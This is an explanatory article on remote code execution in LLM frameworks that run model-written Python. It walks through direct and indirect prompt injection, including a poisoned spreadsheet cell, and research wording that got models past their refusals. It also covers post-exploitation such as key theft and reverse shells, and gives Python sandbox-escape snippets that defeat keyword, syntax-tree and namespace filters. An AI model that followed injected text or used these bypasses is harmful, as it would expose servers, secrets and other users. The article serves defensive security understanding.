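# Remote code execution through evaluated model output in LLM frameworks

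## Why language-model frameworks run code that the model writes

Some applications that use large language models ask the model to write a short Python program, then run it on their own server to answer a user's question. They usually do this for arithmetic or data analysis. It becomes a security flaw, called remote code execution through evaluated model output, when someone who can influence the text the model reads can thereby choose what the server runs.

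Most developers take this machinery from a framework, a software library that connects a language model to prompts (the text sent to the model), data and tools. LangChain and LlamaIndex are two of the best known. Harrison Chase released LangChain in the fall of 2022 as a side project of perhaps 800 lines. Three years later, in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) put its downloads at 80 million a month.

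A chain is a fixed sequence of steps, which LangChain's documentation page *Chains* defines as "sequences of calls" to a model, a tool or a data-preparation step. The simplest chain fills in a prompt, calls the model and returns the reply. A chain that runs code does so in an extra step between the model's reply and the user. Frameworks also offer agents, in which the model chooses the tools and their order as it works, and one of these tools often runs Python. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, centers on such agents, though the company still supports the older code as langchain-classic.

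### Why a program gives better answers

LangChain's first release included code execution. In a 2023 Latent Space podcast interview, *The Point of LangChain*, Chase recalled that the release had three ready-made modules, including LLM Math Chain. The interviewer gave the reason for that module, "GPT-3 cannot do math", and Chase agreed.

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided language models to address the problem that a model could break a word problem into sensible steps and still get the arithmetic wrong. In the usual technique, chain-of-thought prompting, the model both wrote out its reasoning in words and did the calculations. In PAL, the prompt instead contained a few worked examples whose solutions were Python programs. The model imitated the examples and wrote a program for the new problem, and an ordinary Python interpreter ran it.

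On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 65.6 percent with chain-of-thought prompting and 72.0 percent by writing programs. The gap widened when researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought prompting then solved about 23 percent and programs about 61 percent. In 16 of the 25 questions the researchers compared, the model's written reasoning was nearly identical with and without the large numbers, which suggests that its errors came mainly from calculation rather than comprehension.

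Gao and colleagues also tested the model without an interpreter, having it write Python and work out the program's result itself. It solved 23.2 percent of GSM8K, so nearly all of the benefit came from running the code. This matters for security because a developer who wanted the accuracy had to execute the programs the model generated.

Giving the model a calculator would have been safer, and others had tried it. Gao and colleagues report that a calculator raised Codex's score on GSM8K by 2.3 percentage points, while whole programs raised it by 6.4. An interpreter can also handle dates, loops and lists. On a task about a small table of penguins, where the question may add or remove a penguin, programs raised the share of correct answers from 79.2 to 93.3 percent. This generality also creates a security risk because, unlike a calculator, an interpreter that can sort a list can also open a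 file.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) described much the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, published the same month. They tested it on financial questions as well as word problems and found an average gain of around 12 percent over chain-of-thought prompting. LangChain implemented Gao and colleagues' technique as a chain named PALChain, whose source code cites their paper.

Exact execution does not guarantee a correct answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that an interpreter will run a wrong program just as it runs a right one, so a mistake in translating the question into code carries through to the answer.

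Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but they still need an interpreter. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Most made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did better, usually by writing a short Python script, though it still made occasional errors. *Close enough?* (2026) observes that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use a tool for larger calculations.

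For tables, whether writing code helps depends on the question. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) compared models that answered directly from structured data with models that wrote code to find the answer. For Mistral-large, writing code raised accuracy from 0.345 to 0.627 on questions that required filtering entries and from 0.460 to 0.654 on questions that required combining them. It lowered accuracy from 0.869 to 0.671 on questions that only required extracting a value. Researchers who build systems to analyze tables still choose code for the harder work. The agents in *SleuthBench* (2026) use a Python tool because models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell, and *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (2026) uses generated Python for all numerical computation.

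### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a café owner uses a web application that answers questions about spreadsheets. The owner uploads this table, whose numbers are invented:

| day | cups |
|---|---|
| Monday | 42 |
| Tuesday | 57 |
| Wednesday | 66 |

The owner then types a question: what is the average number of cups sold per day?

The application's server receives the question, and the framework inserts it into a prompt template, a prepared text with gaps. LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine*, the guide to a component that does this, includes the full template. It begins "You are working with a pandas dataframe in Python" (pandas is a Python library for tables, and a dataframe is its table object). The template gives the dataframe's name, `df`, and has gaps for the first few rows, instructions on what to write, and the user's question.

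The framework sends the completed prompt to the model, which often runs on another company's machines. Back comes a reply, perhaps a sentence of introduction followed by two lines of Python:

```python
average = df["cups"].mean()
print(average)
```

The reply is still only text, so it has not affected the server. The framework extracts the code, typically by looking for the markers that models put around a program, and discards the introductory sentence. It then passes the code to `exec`, a Python function that runs program text, and makes the café's table available under the name `df`. Python adds the three numbers, divides 165 by 3 and prints `55.0`, which the framework captures.

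The framework can show `55.0` directly to the owner, or call the model again with the question and the result to get a sentence such as "The café sold 55 cups a day on average." LlamaIndex's guide demonstrates both options with a table of three cities. When asked which city had the highest population, the model wrote a one-line expression, and Python returned Tokyo. With the second model call switched on, the user received a full sentence that included the population figure.

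Several parties wrote the text that passed through the café's request:

| Text | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| Prompt template and its instructions | The framework's developers, unless the application's developer changed them |
| Rows of the table | Whoever filled in the spreadsheet |
| Question | The user |
| Two-line Python program | The language model |
| Call to `exec` | The framework's developers |
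| `55.0` | The Python interpreter, running the model's program |
| Final sentence | The language model |

The server ran a program written by the model, not by the application's developers or the user, and nobody read it first. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) stress in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* that users of such an application never deal with the model directly, because the framework stands in between. But the user's question and the spreadsheet's rows both reach the model in one block of text, and either can shape the program. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions.

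### What `exec` does, and to which machine

Python has two functions for running text as code. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in functions*, `eval` takes a single expression and returns its value, so `eval('x+1')` returns 2 if `x` is 1. `exec` takes whole statements, such as assignments, loops and function definitions, and returns nothing, which is why the café program had to print its result. By default, both functions run the text in the scope where they are called, with access to the application's variables.

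Evaluating an expression can be as dangerous as running a whole program, because the expression can call functions that do almost anything. LlamaIndex's component uses `eval`, and the company's guide still includes the warning "Arbitrary code execution is possible on the machine running this tool." Python's documentation now has a similar warning for both `eval` and `exec`. It had none in May 2024, according to DanielRuf (2024), in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf*, which asked Python's maintainers to add one. Hair (2024) prompted the request with *An investigation into code injection vulnerabilities caused by generative AI*, which analyzed more than 4,000 Python repositories that used language models.

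Some frameworks provide a REPL (read-eval-print loop) that software can operate without a person at the keyboard. A REPL is an interactive session that reads a line of code, runs it and prints the result. LangChain's *PAL*, an early documentation page, shows an example of a program that PALChain gives to its REPL. The question is how many pets three people have in total if Cindy has four, Marcia has two more than Cindy, and Jan has three times as many as Marcia. The model wrote a function named `solution` that works through those relations in order. PALChain adds a line that prints the function's result, 28, and runs the whole program.

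Python parses source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a structure that shows how the code's parts fit together, before running it. The tree for `2 + 3` has an addition at the top and the two numbers beneath it. A framework can examine this tree without running the code, and several do so to look for forbidden operations.

Security researchers use the term "sink" for the call at which untrusted text takes effect. *LLM4Shell*, a Black Hat Asia talk by Liu, Li and colleagues, describes sinks as "dangerous functions". In the café example, the sink is `exec`, and everything before that call only moves text around.

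The host is the machine that runs the application, together with the account the application runs under. A program given to `exec` normally has the same permissions as the application, so it can read the same files, including any passwords or access keys, and use the same network connections. The café program had these permissions too but did not use them. Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

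Records of such flaws often include a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2023-29374, which is the public reference for a single vulnerability. They also often include a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10.

### Code on a screen, code from an attacker and code from a model

Many chatbots only display the Python they write. That code can also be wrong or harmful, but it does nothing until a person runs it, and that person has a chance to read it first. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, makes a similar distinction. It covers output that an application passes to other software without sufficient checks, and treats people's excessive trust in what a model tells them as a separate problem. It also likens the first case to giving users indirect access to additional functionality.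 In the café application, anyone who can ask a question has some indirect use of the Python interpreter.

Older remote code execution flaws involve no model. A web service might pass the text it receives to `exec`, so an attacker only has to send it a program. When a model writes the code, the attacker can send a request in plain English, and the model turns the request into code. The attack is also less predictable, because the same request may produce different code from one run to the next, or no code.

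Liu, Deng and colleagues formally define a vulnerable function as one that accepts user input *I*, involves a model *M*, and eventually executes code *C*, where *C* comes either from the model's response *M*(*I*) or from *I* itself. A framework function can therefore meet the definition even if it executes the user's own text.

The attacker does not have to be a user, either. Mondoo's *CWE 94*, which reproduces an entry from a public catalog of software weaknesses, gives an example of code injection in which a framework evaluated the response from a model's hosting provider. Whoever controlled that response could supply the code without getting a model to generate it.

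### CWE-1426, a category that few records use

The nonprofit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog in which each number identifies a type of mistake that many products may share, whereas a CVE identifies one vulnerability in one product. In mid-2024, members of the catalog's AI working group wrote an entry for the mistake of trusting a model's output. *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", applies to a product that uses a generative model, whose behavior developers cannot directly control, without adequately checking that the output fits the product's security, content or privacy policy. MITRE adds that developers may rely on input filters and the model's own training because they overestimate how well these work.

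The café application seems to fit this description exactly, but MITRE discourages analysts from assigning CWE-1426 to real vulnerabilities because the entry may still change and is easy to misread. It recommends the much older CWE-94, code injection, when model output goes directly into a component that parses and executes code. MITRE reasons that many prompt injection attacks look like familiar injection attacks, except that the harmful input reaches the vulnerable component through a model.

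Analysts have largely followed the advice. In mid-2026, GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426. GCVE's page for the older CWE-94, *Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection')*, listed 9,303, from all kinds of software. A search for CWE-1426 will therefore miss almost all of the framework cases, and a search for CWE-94 will return them among thousands of flaws unrelated to language models.

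## How injected text becomes code running on the server

The café application ran two harmless lines of Python to answer an ordinary question. An attack on it follows the same steps. The attacker only has to influence the text of the prompt, and doesn't need a fault in Python, the operating system or the model.

### From the prompt to the interpreter

An attacker who is a user types the text as a question, and the framework copies it into the prompt template. The model may then repeat code that the attacker supplied. When Liu and colleagues tested real applications, they asked early on for the final result of `print(1 + 2)`, which a model can provide by copying the expression into its program. Alternatively, the attacker can describe a result in ordinary language, and the model writes the code. Supplying the code takes more skill but gives the attacker control over every character, which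 helps when the framework inspects the code before running it.

The framework extracts the code from the model's reply and discards any warning that the program looks unsafe. The remaining Python string doesn't mark which lines answer the user's question and which follow the injected instructions, and `exec` runs them all with the application's permissions.

The application's developer may never see that call to `exec`. In the 2023 version of LangChain that Liu and colleagues examined, developers created an agent for tables by calling one function, `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`. The agent came with a Python tool whose code called `exec`. Across the 11 frameworks in the study, the path from a function that developers use to one that executes code averaged only two to six calls.

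Their definition of a vulnerable function, with its input *I*, model *M* and code *C*, covers this whole path. In plain notation:

```
A(I) → E(C), where C comes from M(I) or from I
```

*A* is the framework function that the developer calls, and *E* is any function that executes code. The formula doesn't include probability, so a function that passes the model's code to `exec` meets the definition even if the model returns harmless code 99 times out of 100.

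The formula also includes only the user's input, but many applications add other data to the prompt, such as the rows of a table. If *D* stands for that data, the model's response becomes *M*(*I*, *D*), and a person who controls *D* can influence the code without using the application.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this as a user's attempt to override system or developer instructions, which the model should rank above the user's. The best-known form tells the model to ignore the previous prompt. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with the first demonstration.

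An attacker may not need to override any instructions in an application that runs generated code, because the application's template already tells the model to answer with Python. Liu and colleagues found that with LangChain an attacker could simply ask for a piece of code to be run, and the model complied as it would with any normal request.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text in data that an application reads on someone else's behalf. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a model's attacker was also its user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application blurs the line between data and instructions when it retrieves web pages, emails or files and puts them into a prompt. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and found that instructions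 on a web page could affect the model even when human readers could not see them.

An attacker can leave injected text on a public page or in a code repository for an application to retrieve, send it in an email that an assistant will process, or trick a user into pasting it. A short injection may tell the model to fetch a longer one. The attacker can also hide the instructions by telling the model to run a Python program that outputs them, so that a check on the incoming text finds no readable instructions.

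Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text with executing "arbitrary code". They meant that the model follows the text much as a computer follows a program. In a framework that calls `exec` on the model's reply, the retrieved text can also cause actual code to run on the server.

For applications that answer questions about data, the text can arrive in several places:

| Place | Who may be able to write there | When the model reads it |
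|---|---|---|
| Table cell | Anyone who fills in the spreadsheet, or a web form that feeds it | When the template includes that row, or a program prints it and the framework sends the output back to the model |
| Column name | Whoever made the file | Whenever the template includes a sample of rows, since pandas normally prints the headings with them |
| Database row | A customer, applicant or other outsider whose entry the database stores | When a query returns it |
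| Retrieved document | The author of the page or file | When the application's search step selects it |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack from earlier work by Pedro and colleagues. The attacker added a record to a database of job postings. The record's text was harmless in the database, but it contained an instruction for the model to ignore its other instructions and answer that there were no postings. A user who later asked the chatbot about jobs could get that false answer. An attacker can use the same route to execute code if the chatbot answers by writing Python.

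Planted text can also outlast a single request. In memory poisoning, the attacker's text remains in the information an agent keeps for later use. *CIBER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run code, tests this attack alongside direct and indirect injection.

### A poisoned spreadsheet, step by step

Suppose the café's owner keeps the sales table in a shared spreadsheet that a supplier can also edit. The supplier adds a `notes` column and, in Monday's row, writes a short paragraph addressed to any software that analyzes the table. In it, the supplier claims that the figures are valid only if the program ends with an extra line, and provides that line. In a harmless demonstration, the line could be `print(6 * 7)`.

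Some days later the owner uploads the spreadsheet and asks for the average number of cups sold per day. The framework copies the first few rows into its template, so the supplier's paragraph now stands in the prompt near the owner's question. Suppose the model follows it. The reply then contains this program:

```python
average = df["cups"].mean()
print(average)
print(6 * 7)
```

The framework extracts all three lines and passes them to `exec`. Python prints `55.0` and then `42`. The `42` shows that someone other than the owner chose part of what the server ran. An attacker with worse intentions would supply a line that prints nothing, so the owner would read the usual sentence about 55 cups and have no reason to look further.

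The supplier never had an account on the application. The application's logs show a trusted user asking an ordinary question, and a filter that checks users' questions for suspicious wording would pass this one. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text.

If the paragraph were in row 400 instead, a template that shows only the first few rows would leave it out. It could still reach the model if the agent works in several rounds. The model's first program might print row 400, and the framework would return that output to the model before the model writes its next program.

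### What gets in the attacker's way

The supplier's plan depends on the model following the note, and models often do not. It is also hard for an outsider to tell what happened, because replies vary from run to run and a model may write a plausible result when no code has run. To check whether code had run, Liu and colleagues asked each application for the hash of a random string (a long fingerprint computed from it), the decoded form of a scrambled text, and the result of a sum with large numbers. They concluded that an application could probably execute code if it got at least two of the three right.

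Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a request for a program that runs system commands on a server may well look harmful. Refusal works less well when the dangerous program looks like normal work. A data analysis program may legitimately need to open a file or download a table, and the model has no information about which files on the server are confidential.

The template can also hinder an attack. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, places the user's question inside a long prompt that gives the number of rows and columns and asks for Python code in a particular form. Liu and colleagues found that attacks that worked on LangChain often failed in frameworks with templates like this. They think the templates diluted the attack texts, which were always much shorter, so the injected instruction looked out of place and the model attended to the other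 text instead. They add that safety training may explain some of the failures.

Liu and colleagues overcame these obstacles with more persuasive wording. They told models to forget earlier instructions, to begin their answers with an agreeable phrase, or to try because there was no risk. They also split requests into parts. Of the 17 framework flaws they could trigger through a prompt, 11 needed wording of this kind, and it worked for all 11.

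A security boundary has to hold whatever an attacker writes and however often they try. An operating system that denies an account access to a file will deny every repeated request. A model's refusals do not provide this protection, because its output is random and an attacker who is refused can try again. Refusals also depend on the model, which the application's developer may replace, and on the wording of the prompt. Liu and colleagues note that many different prompts can lead to the same code, so a list of forbidden phrases cannot cover them all.

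Dilution is an even weaker protection because it is a side effect of the long template that PandasAI's developers wrote to get better answers. A shorter template in the next release, or a model that handles long prompts better, could remove it without anyone noticing. An attacker can also write a longer injection, since a spreadsheet cell has room for many paragraphs.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reach a similar conclusion from a different kind of attack. They built a web application called TicketOracle and tried to make its model send network requests that the server should not have sent. Susceptibility varied widely across five scenarios and seven models. They concluded that the vulnerability lay in the application around the model, while the model affected how likely an attack was to succeed. They compare the model in some of these systems to a confused deputy, a program with legitimate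 authority that an outsider tricks it into using.

### How often injection succeeds against 2026 models

Those odds have improved quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent did a normal task and the participant controlled one piece of the data it read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it, like the sentence about 55 cups.

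Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 percent of all attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers seldom have.

The number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of leveling off. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked against the others 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who does not know which model an application uses can therefore develop attacks against a highly resistant one.

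These models are now at least a generation old. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79 percent of indirect attacks in an internal automated test, up from 96.23 percent, and 99.99 percent of direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injection was also the harder problem for the earlier GPT-5.6. Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

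At a failure rate of 0.21 percent per attempt, about 330 independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of success. Real attempts are not fully independent. In the competition, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, however often participants tried. Still, a user who attacks directly can send hundreds of questions, whereas the café's supplier has to wait for the owner to upload the file.

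PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives higher figures for some of the same models. PromptArmor sells security services to companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but it publishes results for each model. Attacks hidden in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, succeeded in 4.3 percent of cases against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6 percent against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 percent against Claude Fable 5.2. The rate was 50.0 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model whose weights anyone can download, and 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5. A developer's choice of model can change the risk more than tenfold.

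None of these percentages measures the risk for a chain like the café's. In the competition, attackers had to get an agent to take a particular harmful action, which often meant getting it to choose a certain tool. A chain like the café's runs every program the model returns, so the attacker doesn't have to influence the choice of tool and only needs to get an extra line into a program the model was going to write anyway. That may make the attack easier, although a strange line in a short program may also be easier for a model to recognize.

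### What the running code can reach

Once the interpreter runs the attacker's line, the model's caution no longer matters, and the line can do whatever the application's account can do.

The easiest secrets to reach are often in the environment variables, a set of named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Developers commonly keep passwords and access keys there to avoid writing them into source code. Liu and colleagues found that most applications stored their OpenAI API key this way. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the developer's expense. Code running inside the application is allowed to read these variables because the application needs them itself.

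The account can usually read the application's source code, including prompts that its owners may regard as trade secrets, and perhaps configuration files for logging in to other machines. A neighboring folder may contain spreadsheets that other customers uploaded. If the account can also write files, the attacker can change existing files or create new ones.

Code running on the application's server can also connect to machines that an outsider cannot reach. A company database, for example, may accept connections only from the company's own machines, including that server. If the server can reach the internet, the attacker's code can download a larger program or open a reverse shell, which is a connection from the server to the attacker's machine. The attacker can then send commands over that connection without using the model or the prompt. Liu and colleagues opened reverse shells on most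 of the applications where they could run code at all. On a few, they also gained the rights of the root user, who controls the whole machine, either because the application already ran as root or because permissions were set carelessly.

An attacker who can run code on the server also puts the application's other users at risk. If the application's account has permission to change its source files, the attacker can rewrite the application, and the altered version then serves everyone. Attacks that only manipulate a chatbot's answers normally affect just the attacker's own conversation.

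Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on copies of real applications, installed on their own machines to avoid disrupting the public versions. In one demonstration, they changed the main source file of an application that answered questions about uploaded tables, so that it replied "I don't know!" to users who asked about their data. In another, they altered the page to tell visitors that they needed a secret token to continue and to offer a file for download, which in a real attack would have contained malware.

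The least noticeable attack the researchers demonstrated targeted applications that ask each user for a personal API key. The researchers added code that recorded every key and sent it to the attacker. The application still answered questions correctly, so users had no sign that anything had changed.

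## Why filtering Python source does not confine it

A developer who wants to keep `exec` can add a filter, which checks the program after the framework extracts it from the model's reply and before Python runs it. A blocklist filter rejects programs that contain any listed item, and an allowlist filter accepts only programs made up entirely of listed items. Some frameworks also remove dangerous functions from the environment in which the program will run.

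These defenses range in complexity from a search for forbidden words to a purpose-built interpreter. All of them run in the same process as the application, so a program that gets past them has the application's permissions.

### Searching for forbidden words

A keyword filter looks for text such as `import os`, `open(` or `eval`. It ignores Python's grammar, so it rejects some harmless programs and accepts some dangerous ones. If the café's table had a column called `retrieval_time`, the filter would reject any program that used it, because "retrieval" contains "eval".

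A program can also use a forbidden word without containing it:

```python
getattr("cups", "up" + "per")()
```

`getattr` takes an object and a name, given as a string, and returns the attribute with that name, meaning a value or function attached to the object. This line calls `upper` and returns `CUPS` without containing the word "upper". The developer could add `getattr` to the list, but Python has other ways to look things up by name. The program can also build the name from numbers, reverse a backwards spelling of it, or read it from a table cell that the attacker may have filled in.

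### Searching the syntax tree

A better filter parses the program and searches its abstract syntax tree. It can reject an import statement or a call to `eval` without also rejecting the name `retrieval_time`, which happens to contain "eval". LangChain added a check of this kind to PALChain, and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel inspects the tree of an expression before evaluating it.

The tree contains the code as written, but not the values the code will produce when it runs. Suppose a filter forbids the attribute `cups`:

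```python
class Order:
    pass

order = Order()
order.cups = 42

order.__dict__["cu" + "ps"]
```

Python keeps the attributes of most objects in a dictionary, and the last line returns 42 by reading it from there. In the syntax tree, the forbidden name appears only as two short strings. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, pointed out this gap in a restricted mode whose developer had invited others to break it. The developer had replaced `getattr` and analyzed the tree, which Stinner called "not enough".

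Python also has several ways to do the same thing, and a blocklist has to cover them all. For example, a filter may reject every function call written with parentheses, but Python also calls a function when a programmer puts its name above a definition as a decorator, and it calls an object's methods when a program adds, compares or indexes objects. Treebox, a puzzle in a 2022 Google hacking contest, restricted Python at the level of the syntax tree. Contestants solved it 268 times, which made it the easiest or most popular puzzle in its category, according to *Python "sandbox" escape*, a gynvael.coldwind.pl page begun in 2013 and updated after the contest.

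### Removing the names and leaving the objects

With a restricted namespace, the framework runs the program without inspecting it, but removes or replaces Python's built-in functions. Van Rossum (2009), Python's creator, described this in a mailing-list discussion as the traditional way to build a Python sandbox. The program gets a limited dictionary of built-ins and a substitute import function that allows only certain modules. LlamaIndex's `safe_eval` similarly limits the built-ins.

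In *Beware eval()*, an early piece of advice to Python learners, Reilly recommended calling `eval` with an empty dictionary of built-ins and judged this "fairly safe". Disguising a name then no longer helps the attacker, because looking up `open` fails however the name is spelled in the source.

It isn't, as two harmless expressions show:

```python
eval("object", {"__builtins__": {}})
eval("(5).__class__.__base__", {"__builtins__": {}})
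```

The first fails because the name `object` no longer exists. The second returns the class `object` anyway, having reached it from the number 5. Every Python value has a link to its class, and every class has a link to the class it is based on:

| Expression | Result |
|---|---|
| `(5).__class__` | `int`, the class of whole numbers |
| `int.__base__` | `object`, the class on which all others are based |
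| `int.__subclasses__()` | A list of classes based directly on `int`, including `bool` |
| `object.__subclasses__()` | A list of the loaded classes based directly on `object` |

Some values need an extra step. The class of `True` is `bool`, which is based on `int`, but the climb always ends at `object`.

Each class also keeps a list of its immediate subclasses that are still in memory, according to Python's reference documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Looking for a way to track all subclasses of a given class*. Brandl (2009) added an entry for this feature to the documentation, with `int` and `bool` as the example. A program can reach every class in the process by starting at `object` and requesting the subclasses of each class it finds.

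The list covers only classes whose definitions Python has already executed, as Murray (2017) explained in a reply to a bug report. This limit offers little protection in a web application, which has normally loaded a web framework, a table library and much of Python's standard library before the first question arrives. If the café application's developers had written a class called `PriceList`, a program given only the number 5 could find it and read the prices. It could use the same method to find classes that work with files.

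Removing the built-ins therefore only removes names from one dictionary. The objects stay in memory because the application needs them. In the 2009 discussion, the developer Ivan Krstić wrote that untrusted code without file access or imports could still break out through `object.__subclasses__`. Krstić also named two attributes of generators (functions that produce values one at a time) that expose Python's internal records of running code.

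The Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* gives a simpler example from an older version of Python. A program received one open file and was supposed to use only that one, but it could get the file's class and use that class to open any other file.

Python's documentation encouraged the mistake by describing how to override the built-ins for `eval`, which readers could take as a way around the general warning about running untrusted text. In March 2026 the maintainers accepted a correction, *Warn that overriding \_\_builtins\_\_ for eval is not a security mechanism* (StanFromIreland, 2026).

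### rexec and pysandbox

Python once shipped with its own restricted namespace. The Python 1.4 documentation compared it to a padded cell and said that untrusted code "cannot break out". Grail, a web browser written in Python, used it, for example, to run small programs from web pages.

Python's `rexec` module combined a blocklist with an allowlist, according to the Python documentation's *rexec* page. It blocked three built-in functions by name, on the reasoning that nearly all the others were harmless, and allowed 18 built-in modules. By default, a program could open any file for reading but none for writing.

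Python 2.2 introduced "new-style classes", which made built-in types behave like ordinary classes. A program could now get the type of an object it had and use that type to make a new one. The mailing-list thread *recec & Bastion* explains that this got around the read-only rule for files. Van Rossum disabled the `rexec` module in January 2003 with the log message "Sabotage rexec.py. It is not safe since the new-style classes." (gvanrossum, 2003, *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47*). Python 3 removed the module.

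The restrictions in `rexec` depended on details of Python that other developers changed for unrelated reasons, so it became less secure even though nobody had weakened the module itself. In 2009, a developer called Tav proposed reviving restricted execution. He believed that two holes remained in Python 2.5 and that six lines of code would close them. In the discussion van Rossum had started, Benjamin Peterson objected that even if Tav's patch closed every hole, later versions of Python would surely introduce new ones.

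Tav also published a sandbox, `safelite.py`, and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner thought the idea was still promising and built pysandbox on it. Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, described the design as an allowlist for built-in functions and a blocklist for the attributes of objects. Two years later, Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, gave a history of what followed:

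| When | What got past the sandbox | Stinner's response |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after the first release in June 2010 | Changing the dictionary that held the built-in functions | Blocked common ways of changing any dictionary |
| Just after that fix | Changing the same dictionary through another of its methods | Blocked that method |
| Seven months later | Long calculations that ignored the time limit, and a known bug that crashed Python | Dropped the time limit and blocked access to a class's bases |
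| Autumn 2013, within a day of a public challenge starting | An error message that displayed lines from any file, and an error record that led to the application's variables | Blocked the function and attributes involved |

Python's built-in `compile` function prepares source text for running. When the text contains a syntax error, the error message shows the offending line, which Python looks up in whatever file the caller named. Stinner had blocked every function meant for opening files, but a program could still use `compile` to read a file one line at a time, and this convinced him to give up.

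To be sure no other function had a similar side effect, someone would have to audit the whole interpreter. Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of C code in two of its main directories, and a single bug in them could defeat the sandbox.

The protections had also made pysandbox nearly useless. For instance, a program could not delete an entry from a dictionary. Stinner wrote that it was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`, and concluded that the whole Python process had to run inside an external sandbox. Another Python core developer, Coghlan (2013), agreed in *The pysandbox project is broken*. He trusted only operating-system mechanisms, such as Linux containers, and even those only "remotely".

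### Accepting only listed syntax

One participant in *The pysandbox project is broken*, who signed as Josiah, suggested keeping only the features known not to lead to an attack. The advantage of such an allowlist over a blocklist is that it rejects any new kind of Python statement until somebody approves it, instead of letting it through until somebody notices.

RestrictedPython, a package that grew out of the web framework Zope, replaces Python's `compile` with a version that accepts only a subset of the language. Its developers say this is not enough by itself, because a program in the subset could still call any library. So they combine it with a restricted namespace and guard functions that check each attribute a program reads or changes. The guards reject names that begin with an underscore, so a program cannot simply write `(5).__class__`.

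It can, or could, write this:

```python
"{0.__class__}".format(5)
```

Python's `format` method fills placeholders in a string, and a placeholder can name an attribute. For example, `'{0.__class__}'.format(1)` returns the text `<class 'int'>`. The forbidden name `__class__` is inside a string, where RestrictedPython did not check it, and Python looks it up only when the program runs. *CVE-2023-41039*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that all known versions of the package had this flaw. Because `format` returns only text, an attacker could use the flaw to read secrets but not to call functions.

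A later flaw involved `except*`, a way to handle several errors at once that Python 3.11 introduced and RestrictedPython 6.0 added to its allowlist in November 2022. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), a bug in Python itself made the interpreter treat one type of object as another when a program used this statement, which could let the program bypass the restrictions. Someone had reviewed and approved the new syntax, but the bug was in the interpreter's C code. RestrictedPython 8.0 removed the statement in January 2025.

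RestrictedPython's *Changes* lists two more vulnerabilities from the same period, one involving attributes that exposed Python's internals and one involving information attached to error messages. It also shows how much work an allowlist takes to maintain. The developers review the syntax changes in each new version of Python. They allowed the statement `...`, which does nothing, in May 2019, banned it again that September because its security implications were not completely clear, and allowed it once more in May 2026.

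RestrictedPython is probably the most carefully maintained of these filters, and four recorded vulnerabilities between 2023 and early 2025 is not a terrible record for software of this kind. But its developers state in the documentation that it is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

### An interpreter that runs only listed operations

The strictest in-process defense avoids `exec`. Hugging Face built this kind of defense for smolagents, its library for agents that act by writing Python. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that the library's local executor parses the program, walks through the syntax tree and carries out each operation with its own code. If the executor has no code for an operation, the program stops with an error.

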